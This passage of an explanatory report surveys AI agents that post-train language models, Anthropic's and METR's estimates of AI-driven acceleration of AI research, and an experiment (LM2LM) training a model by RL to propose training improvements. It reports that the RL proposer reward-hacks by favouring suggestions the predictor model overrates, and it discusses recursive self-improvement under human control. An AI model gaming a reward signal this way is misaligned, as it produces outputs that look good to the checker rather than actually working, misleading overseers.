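| BFCL | 1.7% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| HealthBench, easier questions | 19.1% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
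| Overall | 18.1% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The overall score weights the tests so that closing the whole gap between the base models and the developers' versions on any one test adds about 6.2 points. Base models score 18.1 percent when given examples. Opus 4.6 closed 15 percent of the remaining gap in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol later closed 55 percent. The models that agents train now do better than the developers' versions at function calling but far worse at hard mathematics and writing. The later results don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best agents may now do better than these results show.

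### The guidance people build in

Some of the progress comes from people telling agents how to train models. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, found that even strong agents made elementary mistakes when they had only a command line, such as preparing data in the wrong chat format. They wrote down what experienced engineers do and turned it into rules and scripts for four parts of the job:

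- **Data.** The agent must look at how the test presents its questions before it decides on a format for the training examples. It then checks the examples for duplicates, garbage and leaked test questions.
- **Training.** The agent must use one established training program and do a small trial before a large run. It may use RL only if recent results give a reason to, and it must state what the reward is.
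- **Evaluation.** The agent runs the real test, reads 15 randomly chosen answers and classifies the main failures as problems of data, training or prompt format.
- **Planning and records.** The agent logs every experiment and sets a goal for the next one, with a criterion for success.

With this guidance, GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 percent, and the score of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.1 to 19.6 percent. The researchers also tested removing one part of the guidance at a time on the larger Qwen base model. Without the training rules, GPT-5.4's score fell from 32.6 to 20.2 percent, below the 26.7 percent it reached with no guidance. Either the parts depend on one another or results vary a lot from run to run, so the experiment doesn't reliably show how much each part contributes.

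TrainExplorer's developers noticed that agents tend to settle on SFT at the start and then only adjust it, and that agents change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. They gave the agent a library of more than 300 research papers from which to list possible methods, and made it change one component per experiment. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 percent with this system and 31.7 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The seven-point difference comes from people's decisions about how to do research, using papers written largely by people.

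The alternative is to train a model to do post-training. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline turned datasets, mostly from published papers, into 281 practice tasks. Frontier models attempted the tasks with extra guidance. The researchers kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and improved the model it was training, then used them for supervised fine-tuning of two open Qwen models.

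The larger Qwen model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0 percent after the SFT. It had completed at least one training run on 15 of the 28 tasks before the SFT, and did so on all 28 afterwards. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3 percent after SFT on sessions that passed both filters, compared with 30.7 or 26.1 percent when the researchers applied only one.

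A model can evidently learn to train other models, but this one learned by distillation from stronger models. Gao and colleagues say their work stops short of recursive self-improvement because they have not used the trained model to train a better version of itself. Their model has 35 billion parameters, while the models it trains have at most 4 billion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Training a frontier model takes far more than ten hours and one chip, and developers publish little about how they do it. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reports that Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

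Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/8, or about 56 hours, so engineers finish about 1.8 times as many projects. If each project needed as much code as before, the amount of code would also rise only 1.8-fold. An eightfold rise must mean that projects now contain more code or that people spend their time differently.

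The main question is therefore how much the extra code is worth. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumed that it is as good and as concise as older code. Using several economic models, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. METR (2026) had considered an earlier survey of Anthropic staff weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

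Anthropic's other evidence comes from tests with fixed goals. The company gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models over time, but the company cautions against taking 52 as the speedup for real training, because the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

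In a project on weak supervision, Claude also had to come up with the experiments. The problem was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scores 0 percent if the strong model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor got 60 percent on a test and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a method that recovers 23 percent of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent, and one that recovers 97 percent would bring it to 79.4 percent.

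Two researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents had much more working time than the two people, but they designed every experiment themselves, which is a large part of a researcher's job. People chose the problem and created the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, a common difficulty with methods developed on small models.

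People still do best at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, the figure was 51 percent. This test favors Claude because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

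By September 2026, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", its name for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that any decision to do so should depend on keeping human control and on democratic choices.

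### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Company figures on code and tasks don't show whether the models are improving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

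METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

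METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

It is easy to misread this as meaning that AI does 80 percent of the research. Call the earlier rate of progress 1. The current rate is then 1.9, and the additional progress is 0.9. If AI caused 80 percent of the addition, it contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 0.72/1.9 = 38 percent of current progress. The other 62 percent consists of the old rate and 0.18 from other causes. For a rate $m$ times the old one, AI's share is

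$$\frac{0.8\,(m-1)}{m}.$$

The result depends strongly on which estimate of the acceleration is right:

| Current rate compared with the old one | Source of the estimate | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 7% |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 23% |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the interval | 27% |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 38% |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the interval | 51% |

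This calculation adds the causes together. If they multiply instead, AI's factor is $1.9^{0.8} = 1.67$, and the rate without it would be 1.14, or 40 percent below the current one. Both versions leave out whatever AI contributed before October 2025, although Anthropic's engineers were already using coding agents by then. They also cover all of Anthropic's work on its models, including pretraining, so the 38 percent does not measure RL's contribution.

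In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check that evidence. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

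Earlier, in a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version included details that the public one left out, namely a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

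### How much faster research could become

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws on the assessment to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

The argument has three steps. First, models improve through better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to provide half the progress. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while computing power still provides 0.5, better methods must provide 1.5, three times as much as before. Second, finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so three times the output takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range at this step is roughly four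 to nine times the labor. Third, each discovery makes the next one harder, which raises the figure to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

If AI then makes researchers even faster, the gains could compound. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic expects further acceleration too, arguing that most progress in AI comes from steady trial and error and little from rare insights, so AI could speed up research a great deal even if people keep choosing its direction.

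Because the second step squares the gain, a small change in the starting figure has a large effect. If the estimate is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the contribution from better methods rises from 0.5 to 1.22, a factor of 2.4, which requires about six times the labor. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the factor is 1.64, which requires only 2.7 times the labor. Both figures leave out Cotra's third step, but the published data are compatible with either a very large speedup of researchers or a fairly modest one.

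There are other reasons for doubt. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where RLVR works best, so less defined work may have sped up less. It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a one-time jump after a single year, a problem that also affects OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as a jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Faster work at one stage can also cause delays at another, as at Anthropic, where human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

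John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. In his view, attempts to have AI models train new ones have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The weak-supervision result suggests that this may be changing on well-defined problems, but it did not transfer cleanly to larger models, which supports his caution.

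AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. METR's main interval lies clearly above 1, and the evaluators saw evidence for AI's role that they could not publish. The size of the effect, and whether it will compound, are much less certain.

### Whether skills from RL improve later training

RL probably helped produce the agents that now do this research. They write code, run it and recover from errors over long tasks, and RL added most to this kind of work in controlled experiments. But Claude's abilities also come from pretraining and SFT, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of how well Claude does research with and without RL. According to a passage from METR's assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, the evaluators received internal metrics on RL. The published estimate doesn't isolate RL's effect.

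The most direct evidence comes from a much smaller experiment. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used RL to train a model to suggest better ways of training other models. Their method, LM2LM, starts from Qwen3.8-27B and addresses an obvious problem, which is the cost of the reward. Training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours. A modest RL run needs rewards for 25,600 suggestions, so testing all of them would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. The researchers therefore had another language model predict most of the results:

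1. The model in training, called the proposer, sees a description of a small language model and the results of earlier experiments. It suggests a change to the architecture, the training objective or the optimization.
2. A second language model, whose parameters stay fixed, predicts how much the change will help. Its prompt contains the results of real experiments, at first 100 of them.
3. RL rewards the proposer for suggestions with high predicted gains, with a bonus for variety and penalties for suggestions that repeat earlier ones or don't work.
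4. From time to time, the researchers carry out some of the highest-rated suggestions and add the measured results to the second model's prompt.

The last step limits reward hacking. Without it, the proposer increasingly makes suggestions that the second model overrates, and the predictions eventually become worse than random guesses.

The researchers then tested the proposer on models and training setups that it had not practiced on, and trained the small models for real. They measured the gain as the fall in bits per byte, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. These are the results for ordinary language models, which predict text one token at a time:

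| Proposer | Average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte | Suggestions that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past experiments in the prompt | +4.0 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after SFT on those experiments | −12.2 | 71.5% |
| GPT-6-sol | +6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past experiments in the prompt | +6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | +17.1 | 39.2% |

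Before RL, the proposer's average suggestion made the small models worse, and after RL it made them clearly better. The gain also extended to a family of models not used in the training. LM2LM's advantage over OpenAI's GPT-6-sol is less solid than the averages suggest. With past experiments in its prompt, GPT-6-sol made fewer harmful suggestions, and LM2LM beat it in only 51.7 percent of direct comparisons. LM2LM's higher average must therefore come more from the size of its wins and losses than from how often it won.

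This experiment comes close to the test for recursion, which compares how much a model improves the same learner before and after the model itself is improved. The proposer improved the same small models more after it was trained with RL than before. RL can therefore teach a skill that makes later training better, at least when developers train for that skill directly. The experiment does not show whether RL on mathematics or ordinary programming would have the same effect.

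People chose the tasks, built the reward and selected the first experiments, and the proposer worked on models far smaller than itself. This was not a closed loop of self-improvement, which would require the proposer to suggest a change to its own training that produced a better proposer.
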